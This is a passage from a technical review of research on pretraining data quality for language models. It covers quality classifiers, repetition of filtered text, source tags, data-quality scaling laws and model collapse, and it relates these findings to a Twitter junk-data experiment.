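The team scales scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. A model that answers 62.5% of four-option questions correctly would score 50. Across ten ways of selecting text, the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, so the small models were a good guide to the larger ones. The team could not explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

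When the number of training tokens is fixed, weak text takes the place of other text, so it can lower a model's score without doing any harm. If half of a 100-billion-token corpus taught nothing and did no harm, the model would probably score about as well as one trained on 50 billion good tokens. To separate wasted training from harm, researchers have to add the weak text to the good text and train for longer.

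### Which subjects gain and lose

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. For some, they filtered C4 with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. The classifier gives high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions. The table shows the change in performance relative to a model trained on all of C4. The average also includes two groups of questions not shown.

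| Text kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| Best 84% | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Best 73% | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Best 46% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Worst 73% | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.1 |

Two of these models each trained on 73% of the corpus, so the amount of text can't explain the 4.3-point difference between their averages. Removing the best-rated quarter of C4 lowered the average more than removing the worst-rated quarter raised it, which suggests that keeping good pages matters more than removing bad ones.

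The results by subject are harder to explain, because the kind of text a filter rates highly doesn't predict which subjects it will help. The classifier rates books highly, yet every cut of low-rated pages made the models worse at questions about books, and removing the best-rated pages made them better. It gives biomedical and academic documents low ratings, yet the lightest cut improved the models most on questions in those subjects. Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text.

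In other runs, Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources. Removing the social text, about 1% of the total, raised the average by 0.4 points, while removing books, about 7%, lowered it by 2.7. Any harm from that amount of social text was too small to detect.

### One quality classifier, step by step

The *DataComp-LM* team's best filter is a simple classifier made with fastText, a program that quickly learns which words and word pairs are typical of each class. They first removed spam, repetitive pages and other unusable text with simple rules copied from RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. They then took four steps.

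1. They collected about 400,000 example documents, half of them positive. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random pages from the cleaned web text. Nobody graded individual documents, because each one took its label from its source.
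2. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. They used it to score the cleaned pages.
4. They kept the top 10% and discarded the rest.

Some of the positive examples were selected using Reddit users' votes. Popularity therefore counts in a post's favour here, but against it under M1, the engagement rule in the Twitter experiment. Highly rated explanations and viral tweets have little in common besides popularity, which suggests that the effect of popularity depends on what a community rewards.

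The team varied the positive examples and the share of pages kept, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens each time. They also reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to world religions, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Positive examples | Share kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
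| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The choice of positive examples mattered more than the threshold. RefinedWeb, which did not use such a classifier, scored 36.9 on Core in a separate comparison at the same scale. Filtering for pages that resemble Wikipedia may therefore have been slightly worse than not using a classifier.

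The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.6% of the pool. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion of them scored 50.8% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 45.8% after training on two trillion tokens of other text, about seven times as many. The models may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests how much computing good text selection can save.

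FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, was filtered with a classifier trained to imitate a language model's ratings. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Llama 3 70B Instruct rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of the original corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

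*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a threshold of 3 gave the best average score for a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 28 billion tokens. Such a short run uses only about 2% of the text that passes the threshold, so it can show which pages improve a model most per token, but not what happens when a longer run has used them all. The filter also raised the share of education, history and politics in the corpus and lowered the share of business, law, film and theatre.

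*DataComp-LM* compared DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu using 6.9-billion-parameter models. After 138 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on Core and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7. After twice as many tokens, the scores were 48.9 and 41.9. The researchers had used Core to develop DCLM-Baseline, so the comparison probably favours their corpus.

### Tuning a corpus to the tests

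A filter can raise test scores by selecting text that resembles the tests. *OLMoE* (2024) attributes DCLM-Baseline's strong MMLU results to the series of experiments used to create the dataset, which targeted MMLU and other benchmarks. This wasn't improper, since developers need some measure of success, but it means that the text these studies call "better" is partly text that suits these tests.

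In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered a large web corpus using several sets of positive examples and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered text. The filter that used the ARC-Easy science test itself as positive examples produced the best ARC-Easy scores. For most other sets, scores also rose as the filter became stricter. With a set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered scores, probably because it selected overly specialised text.

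More surprisingly, they found that models trained on text selected for its resemblance to a trusted collection often did not predict that collection well, even though it had supplied the filter's positive examples. With two of the trusted collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The reason lies in how a classifier scores text. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary documents would give document $x$ the score

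$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is how common such a document is in that collection. Suppose news reports make up 5% of both the trusted collection and the web. They score 0.5. Suppose worked physics problems make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.01% of the web. They score 0.99, and a strict filter takes them first, although the trusted collection holds five times as many news reports. The filter selects what is distinctive about the trusted collection, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that its most distinctive documents were also the closest to the benchmarks.

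They argue that a model can learn more from filtered text than from the trusted text. To test this, they filtered a web corpus to its top 20%, treated that as a new trusted collection, and filtered the web again for the 1% most like it. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained on the first. But the new trusted collection was itself filtered web text, so the result may only show that a stricter filter worked better than a looser one.

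Leaked test questions are a more direct problem. *Gaperon* hid benchmark questions in a large collection of web documents and found that the DCLM classifier ranked them near the top. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents and the leaked questions are among them, they become 20 times as common in the training text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions highly, though less consistently, while Gaperon's classifier did not.

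Leaked test questions probably don't explain the main DCLM results. *DataComp-LM* removed passages from its corpus that matched a question and one of its answers in MMLU or HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and retrained the model. The MMLU score went from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%. Exact matching would miss reworded questions, but the scores should have fallen at least somewhat if memorised answers had produced much of them.

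Another of the team's experiments is consistent with the idea that DCLM-Baseline suits the tests. The team replaced a third of each of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the Core score for C4 by 2.2 points but lowered it for DCLM-Baseline by 1.2. The team also acknowledges that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, where these sources might have helped.

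### Repeating good text or adding weaker text

Strict filters do well in these comparisons partly because they leave enough text for the whole training run. At the 138-billion-token scale, *DataComp-LM* used a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens, so a filter could discard 98% of it and still leave enough to train on without repetition. Developers of the largest models have no such surplus, so they must either repeat the best text or accept weaker text.

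*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through a larger corpus built with RefinedWeb's rules. DCLM-Baseline consists of roughly the best tenth of that corpus, so the two options take the same amount of computing. Ten passes through the better text produced higher scores across a wide range of computing budgets.

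The result depended on a change to the training settings. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly toward zero at each step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. These are the Core scores of 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Each read 252 billion tokens in total, but the amount of distinct text varied.

| Passes | Different tokens | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
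|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With normal weight decay, models trained for ten passes over the same text did 6.1 points worse than models trained on new text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay reduced the gap to 2.7 points. With the best setting, models trained for five passes did only 1.1 points worse and needed a fifth as much text.

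Repetition, however, harmed models more when they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and with too little unique text, repeating DCLM-Baseline was worse than a single pass through the weaker corpus. Fang and colleagues expect that a developer with ample compute and very little text would do better to repeat the larger corpus a few times than the smaller one many times.

They also found that setting the number of copies of each page by its classifier score works better than repeating a whole corpus. When text was scarce, allowing up to five copies of the best pages and fewer of the weaker ones raised the Core score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 34.1 to 41.2. But much of that gain came from controlling duplicates, since a method that favoured variety scored 40.4.

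Practice has moved in the same direction. Ettinger and colleagues compared a flat filter, which treats every page above the threshold alike, with a graded one that repeats better pages more often. The graded filter did better at every level of repetition they tested, and they used it for Olmo 3. The *DataComp-LM* team lists Nemotron-CC, a later web corpus, among the projects that have built on their benchmark or methods. Flat thresholds are still in use. *EngGPT2*, for example, lists FineWeb-Edu among its training data.

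Languages with less text on the web reach the limit sooner. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports on models with a billion parameters trained on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. Most languages had enough text to use each token at most twice, but Arabic required repeating the text ten times when the filter kept 10% of it and five times when it kept 20%. A filtering threshold chosen for English could therefore be too strict for other languages.

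Developers also save some of their best text for the end of pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, describes using quality classifiers to choose web pages for a late training stage. Fang and colleagues tested whether the timing matters by training 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of the weaker corpus and DCLM-Baseline. When the better text made up 20% of the total, the Core score was 41.6 whether it came last or was spread throughout. At 10%, the scores were 41.0 and 41.3. Both corpora consist of ordinary web pages, so these results don't rule out a larger effect of timing for more unusual text, such as a final stage of only tweets.

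### Training on everything

With enough computing, a developer may not need a filter at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how good a model one can possibly get from a corpus $D$, whatever the cost. They estimated

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \text{loss}(D,M,N)$$

by training models of many sizes $M$ for many numbers of steps $N$ on the same text and taking the lowest loss. They measured that loss on three clean collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

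One experiment compared 670 million random tokens from the DataComp-LM pool with five filtered versions of the same text. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the text, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1%. When training used little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But it beat all five filtered versions once models had at least 330 million weights and trained for long enough. These models predicted even FineWeb-Edu's educational pages better when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on filtered text.

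The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of a billion tokens would repeat them about 70 times. The filtered models may have done badly because they had too little text to train on. Mohri and colleagues checked this by giving the DCLM version 100 million tokens, more than its proportional share, and the unfiltered text still gave better results. Scarcity is still part of the explanation, since strict filtering makes text scarce. It also reconciles this result with that of Fang and colleagues, who repeated their filtered text only ten times.

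A filter that kept only English removed 72% of the unfiltered text, so much of what the filters discarded was probably ordinary writing in other languages rather than junk. The experiment shows that a large enough model can benefit from text that developers normally discard, but it is unknown how much spam or clickbait contributed to the benefit.

The computing needed rises steeply with the size of the pool. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool to overtake one trained on the version filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, three passes through two billion tokens, and ten through ten billion. A pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. Models with 80 million weights never caught up on the largest pool.

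Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to produce better models than filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest current pretraining runs, which they put near $5\times10^{26}$. They also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030, a tenth of what would be needed. The trend fits their data closely, but they extrapolate it from ten billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

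The projection also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's fairly loose rules, not with a graded mixture like Olmo 3's, which could keep more of the weaker text while repeating the best. For now, both sides give similar practical advice. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited, and Fang and colleagues expect filters to become looser as budgets grow.

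Nait Saada and colleagues likewise recommend filtering out bad text at scale instead of searching for a tiny "golden" subset. Gunasekar and colleagues expressed the opposite hope in the title of their 2023 paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*. The advice from Nait Saada's team is somewhat at odds with their own results, in which stricter filters usually raised test scores, but the team always had enough text to avoid repeating any.

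### Why random noise does little harm

Adding meaningless text to the training data did little harm in one experiment, which suggests that text does not harm models simply by being bad. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on eight billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the training text was random, and by about 1% when 20% was random. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more noise trained on less real text. The difference was even smaller between models trained on equal amounts of real text.

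The models were also about equally useful for text classification. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's output, the average accuracy on four tests was 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% random tokens. Noise drawn from a narrow range of the vocabulary lowered the average to 69.8%, but that difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

Random text does so little harm because a model can recognise it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of noise, and let $P_c(x)$ and $P_n(x)$ be the probabilities of meeting context $x$ in clean text and in noise. In the mixed corpus, the probability that token $w$ comes next is

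$$P(w\mid x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)P_c(x)P_c(w\mid x)+\alpha P_n(x)P_n(w\mid x)}{(1-\alpha)P_c(x)+\alpha P_n(x)}$$

A sensible English sentence almost never occurs in random text, so $P_n(x)$ is practically zero when $x$ is such a sentence. The formula then reduces to $P_c(w\mid x)$, the correct prediction for clean text. The noise affects only what the model predicts after gibberish, but it still uses training time and some of the model's capacity, which matters more for a small model.

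Mohri and colleagues found the pattern this explanation predicts. In separate runs, they added documents of invented words and extra web pages with shuffled words to their 670-million-token pool. Either addition made a 15-million-parameter model worse. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters, most of the corpora with shuffled pages eventually produced better models than the original pool. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", so a large model can learn something from it. But the shuffled pages made predictions of a document's first token worse, when the model has no context for telling whether the page is shuffled.

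False statements are different because they share their context with true ones. If a tenth of the sentences that begin "The capital of France is" ended with "Copenhagen", the best prediction would give Copenhagen a probability of 10%, however large the model. To look for this problem, Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge web pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. For each question, it found an average of two to six pages that supported the right answer and at most 0.23 that contradicted it. On such academic subjects, false pages seem too rare to mislead a model, though the check was brief and provides little evidence about topics where misinformation is common.

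A tweet in a mixed corpus is probably more like noise than like a false statement. Its length and style mark it as a tweet, so a large model can learn how people write on Twitter without writing that way elsewhere. In the Twitter experiment, however, Llama's continual pretraining consisted entirely of tweets. The same posts might therefore do little harm when scattered through pretraining but much more when they make up all the text in a final stage of training. None of these studies trained models on the same posts in both ways, so this explanation is untested.

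## Theory and small-model experiments on why poor text harms

Comparisons of filtered corpora show that models learn less from some text than from other text, but test scores alone can't explain why. Researchers have looked for explanations using mathematical analysis and experiments small enough to control completely. Poor text may take up some of a model's limited memory, leaving less for good text, or it may dilute the useful information in a corpus. Text generated by models may also lack the variety that later models need.

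### Competition for a model's memory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented people, gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and described them in short biographies built from sentence templates. There are about $2.1\times10^{14}$ ways to combine these details, so one person's details carry 47.6 bits of information. If a model's total loss on those details is $\ell$, the number of bits it has learned about the person is

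$$\log_2\left(2.1\times10^{14}\right)-\frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

A model that guesses evenly among all the combinations scores zero bits per person, and one that knows every detail scores 47.6. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these bits for all the people, included a smaller amount for the names, and divided by the number of weights.

Models with one million to half a billion weights stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights can store the details of roughly four million people.

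Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of people from a second group of 100 million. These biographies are as well written as the others, but they count as junk because their facts recur so rarely that storing them is almost useless. For a run with 200,000 useful people, Allen-Zhu and Li report an average of 0.2 appearances per junk person, although their stated proportions imply about 1.4. The table compares the useful knowledge stored per weight with that of a model trained without junk for 100 exposures, meaning each useful fact appeared 100 times.

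| Junk (7/8 of tokens) | Tag on useful text | Exposures | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 3/4 |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 1 |
| 1,000 people | No | 100 | 1 |

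The model stored less after 1,000 exposures with junk than after 100 without it, despite 80 times as much training. With 1,000 exposures to clean text, a model stores about two bits per weight, so junk still reduced the stored knowledge by a factor of about 2.6.

Limited capacity is only part of the explanation, since longer training on the same mixture recovered much of the loss. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses an ideal learner, which makes the best possible use of a fixed capacity. Suppose fact-rich text makes up a share $r$ of the corpus, and a given fact appears in a share $p$ of that text. Each bit of memory used for the fact then reduces prediction loss by about $rp$ bits per document. If using that memory for ordinary web text would reduce loss more, the learner should leave the fact out. Below some value of $r$ or $p$, the learner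 may therefore store none of the fact-rich text, even with enough capacity for all of it. In the biography experiment, though, useful facts appeared far more often than junk facts, so an ideal learner would have stored the useful facts and ignored the junk. The twentyfold loss therefore suggests that junk mainly made learning slower and less efficient.

### Why a source tag helps

The tag in the table is a single special token at the start of each useful biography. It carries no information about quality, yet at 100 exposures it reduced knowledge loss from 95% to 50%.

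The tag probably helps because it lets the model distinguish useful biographies from junk. A large model can recognise random noise, but junk biographies look exactly like useful ones. Without a tag, nothing in the text shows whether an unfamiliar name will appear again, so each junk biography pushes the weights toward storing details with no further use. These updates can disturb facts the model has only partly learned. With a tag, the model can learn to predict specific details after the tag and average ones elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li showed the tag's effect but did not trace this process inside the network.

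The same reasoning would explain why junk about only 1,000 people did no harm. The model soon learned those facts, and further repetitions then changed its weights very little.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested tags on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text and calculated the loss only on the text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% after the same amount of ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A model trained with domain names until the end averaged 50.3% when tested without them.

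Random strings worked as well as the domain names, which suggests that tags help by grouping pages from the same source. The model also learned to connect sources with kinds of answers. It scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the address of a trivia site came before each question, compared with 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts.

A one-point gain is much smaller than the tenfold gain in the biography experiment. Gao and colleagues' main corpus, DCLM-Baseline, had already been strictly filtered, so there was less junk for the tags to separate. They also ran each setting only once, although they report consistent gains across three corpora and four model sizes.

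Later tests leave it uncertain whether tags work by marking quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) showed that those scores had been too coarse. Three quality grades gave no benefit, but scores at least ten times finer saved as many tokens as web addresses did.

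However, Fan and colleagues found that tags helped even when they contained no information about the page. The model averaged 46.7% on nine tests after ordinary training, 47.3% with fine-grained quality scores as tags, and 47.1% with the same five blank tokens on every page. Their analysis suggests that the model used the blank tokens to encode quality on its own. All the pages came from FineWeb-Edu, which excludes pages with low educational scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well tags protect a model from very bad text.

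Tags can also make a model worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings from artificial grammars, adding tags to some strings to identify the rules behind them. They then tested the models without tags. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without tags completed 81% of strings grammatically. A model trained with the most detailed tags completed none, even though half of its training strings had no tag. Given 25 tokens, the two models did about equally well. The tagged model had apparently relied on the tags and not learned to infer the rules from a short prompt.

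Developers have nonetheless begun to use the method. Each pretraining example for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an openly released model, began with its content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information in news text.

### How many poor tokens equal a good one

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 models in 2022, is

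$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The formula treats all tokens as equally valuable.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term $Q$ and replaced the last fraction with $B/(D^bQ^\gamma)$. They trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, one billion or ten billion tokens of C4. In up to half the samples, they swapped half the tokens for random ones. $Q$ is the share of samples left intact. They tested seven levels of quality at each corpus size and repeated each combination three times, which gave them 63 runs to fit.

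The fitted exponents give an exchange rate. For $D_p$ poor tokens to produce the same loss as $D_g$ clean ones, the two data terms must be equal:

$$D_p^{\,b}\,Q^{\gamma}=D_g^{\,b}\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_p=D_g\,Q^{-\gamma/b}$$

One of the paper's two fitting methods gives $b=0.396$ and $\gamma=0.401$. At $Q=0.5$, the ratio $D_p/D_g$ is $0.5^{-1.012}$, or 2.02, so a developer would need 2.02 billion tokens of the half-corrupted text to match one billion clean ones. Those 2.02 billion tokens include 1.01 billion tokens of intact samples. According to the law, then, the developer could delete the corrupted half and get practically the same model with half the compute, which implies that the corrupted text does little to help or harm the model.

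The appendix by Subramanyam and colleagues implies that the effective amount of data is $DQ^{\gamma/b}$. For language modelling, $\gamma/b$ is almost exactly 1, so the effective amount falls almost in proportion to quality. They conclude that it falls more slowly than quality because $\gamma$ is well below 1, but this overlooks the division by $b$. Their conclusion does hold for their other task, English–German translation, where $\gamma/b$ is 0.69 and 1.62 poor tokens match one clean token. Sentence pairs with half their tokens blanked out evidently still taught the model something.

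Their measured losses also reveal some harm that the fitted law misses. These are averages over the three repeats for language modelling.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean text | Loss, half the samples corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 |

At ten billion tokens, the gap is 0.087, while the law predicts 0.050. We can use the clean results to estimate the loss from training on the intact half alone, about five billion tokens. Interpolating linearly between the clean losses at one and ten billion tokens, with tokens on a log scale, gives 3.655, and the true figure is probably lower because the curve flattens. Training on the whole mixture gave a loss of 3.669. At this scale, including the corrupted samples seems to have made the model slightly worse than leaving them out would have, perhaps because a small model trained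 for so long has little spare capacity for noise. Mohri and colleagues likewise found that junk harms small models most.

Random tokens are a crude substitute for poor writing, and there is no agreed way to assign a $Q$ to a tweet. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, used real differences between web pages instead. They ranked pages with two quality classifiers, divided them into six grades, and modelled training as the accumulation of information:

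$$I=\sum_{d} f_d\,M_d\,\log K\left(1-e^{-\lambda R_d/\log K}\right)$$

Here $M_d$ is the number of distinct tokens from grade $d$, $R_d$ is the average number of times each is used, and $f_d$ is the information per token, which is higher for better grades. $K$ is the total number of training tokens, and $\lambda$ depends on model size. The exponential makes each repetition worth less than the one before, so new text of a lower grade can eventually be worth more than another pass through the best text.

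Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion weights. It then predicted the loss of models with up to seven billion weights, with an average error of 0.15%. For a model with 2.5 billion weights, the best mixture according to the law took half its tokens from the top 5% of pages and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that loosening the filter is better than repeating scarce good text too often. But Liu and colleagues left the worst fifth of pages out of every mixture, so their law can't show whether those pages are harmful or merely useless.

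### Models trained on the output of models

Text can also be poor because it lacks variety, even if every sentence reads well. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline that results when models learn from the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a loop in which a model trained on real data generates the training data for a second model, which does the same for a third, and so on. The loop can also consist of repeatedly fine-tuning a pretrained model.

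A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The first model estimates the mean and variance from $n$ real samples, the second from $n$ samples that the first generates, and each later model from its predecessor's samples. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of variance divides by $n$, and on average it is too low by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $t$ generations, the expected variance is

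$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of the original. The estimated mean also drifts, since later models have no real data to correct it.

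Rare words disappear in a similar way. A sample of 2,000 words has about a one-in-seven chance of missing a word that normally occurs once in 1,000. If the next model trains only on a sample without the word, it can't learn the word or reproduce it in the text it generates.

This loss of rare material can change how models improve with more data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe several possible effects, including scaling that stops, scaling that gets worse with each generation, and lost skills. They tested their theory on an arithmetic task and on text from Llama 2.

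### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

The bell-curve loop throws away the real data after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. Some earlier researchers had concluded that accumulating data only delays the decline.

The same example shows why accumulation helps. Generation $i$ now learns from $i$ batches of $n$ samples, one real and the rest synthetic, so each new batch has less influence than the one before. The expected variance becomes

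$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{n\,i^2}\right)$$

The sum of $1/i^2$ stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations there are, so the total loss has a limit. With $n=100$, about 98% of the variance survives indefinitely. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after this constant, describes accumulation as arguably much more realistic than replacement.

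By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that avoiding collapse doesn't require real data to remain a fixed share of the total. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement, but that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. A drawback of accumulation is that the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Some of the protection comes from that larger sample.

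Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from other numbers, and find that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance.

A simpler case shows how a small share can matter so much. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of some real data, but a share $p$ of the $n$ samples comes from a source whose mean is wrong by $\delta$. If both sources have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is approximately

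$$p^2\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More data shrinks only the second term. If $p$ is 1% and $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, the first term is $0.0001\sigma^2$, which exceeds the second beyond 10,000 samples. The argument applies equally to poor human writing that differs systematically from good writing, because it doesn't assume that a machine produced the faulty samples.

Dohmatob and colleagues find in the regression study that larger models can amplify the collapse. Their theory suggests that very large models, beyond the size needed to fit all their training data exactly, may reduce the collapse but not eliminate it.

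The two results are compatible. Accumulation keeps errors from growing without limit over the generations, while strong collapse means that more data stops reducing the error. A sequence of models could therefore remain stable and still perform worse than models trained on clean data. The practical importance of both results depends on how much machine-written text developers collect from the web and whether they can remove the worst of it.

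### Which Twitter results these accounts explain

A shortage of memory can't explain what happened to Llama 3 8B in the Twitter experiment. Its initial loss on the junk posts was 4.57, or about 6.6 bits per token, so memorising all 1.22 million tokens would take about eight million bits. At two bits per weight, its eight billion weights can store 16 billion bits. Even if the model had no free capacity, the tweets would displace only about 0.05% of the information it had stored.

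The biography experiments do fit one smaller finding, that M1's control posts did less harm than its junk posts despite containing more duplicates. This makes sense if repetitive text changes a model very little after the first few repetitions. The experiments also suggest an inexpensive test, in which researchers could put a source tag before every tweet during training and then check whether Llama keeps more of its skills when the tag is absent.

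Scaling laws can explain why a model might learn little from tweets, but not why tweets would damage it. Llama trained on only about 3.7 million tokens of tweets, counting repeats. If those tokens were worthless and mixed into a pretraining corpus of trillions, the laws would predict practically no change in loss. But Llama lost 20 points on science questions answered with a chain of thought. The laws have no term for the order of the text, so they can't represent the effect of a final stage of training only on tweets.

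Model collapse is a closer analogy in one respect, although the Twitter experiment didn't repeatedly train models on other models' output. When a narrow sample replaces all the varied text, models gradually lose material that is rare in the sample or missing from it, and keeping some of the original text protects that material. Similarly, most of Llama's performance loss disappeared when high-quality posts made up a fifth of the M2 mixture. But the theorems about collapse concern real data mixed with generated data, so they don't predict how much good text Llama would need.

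None of these accounts directly predicts thought-skipping after about a million tokens. They describe how many facts a model stores, how well it predicts text on average, and how varied its output remains. Those quantities could barely change even if the model stopped working through questions before answering them.

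## Attempts to reverse the damage

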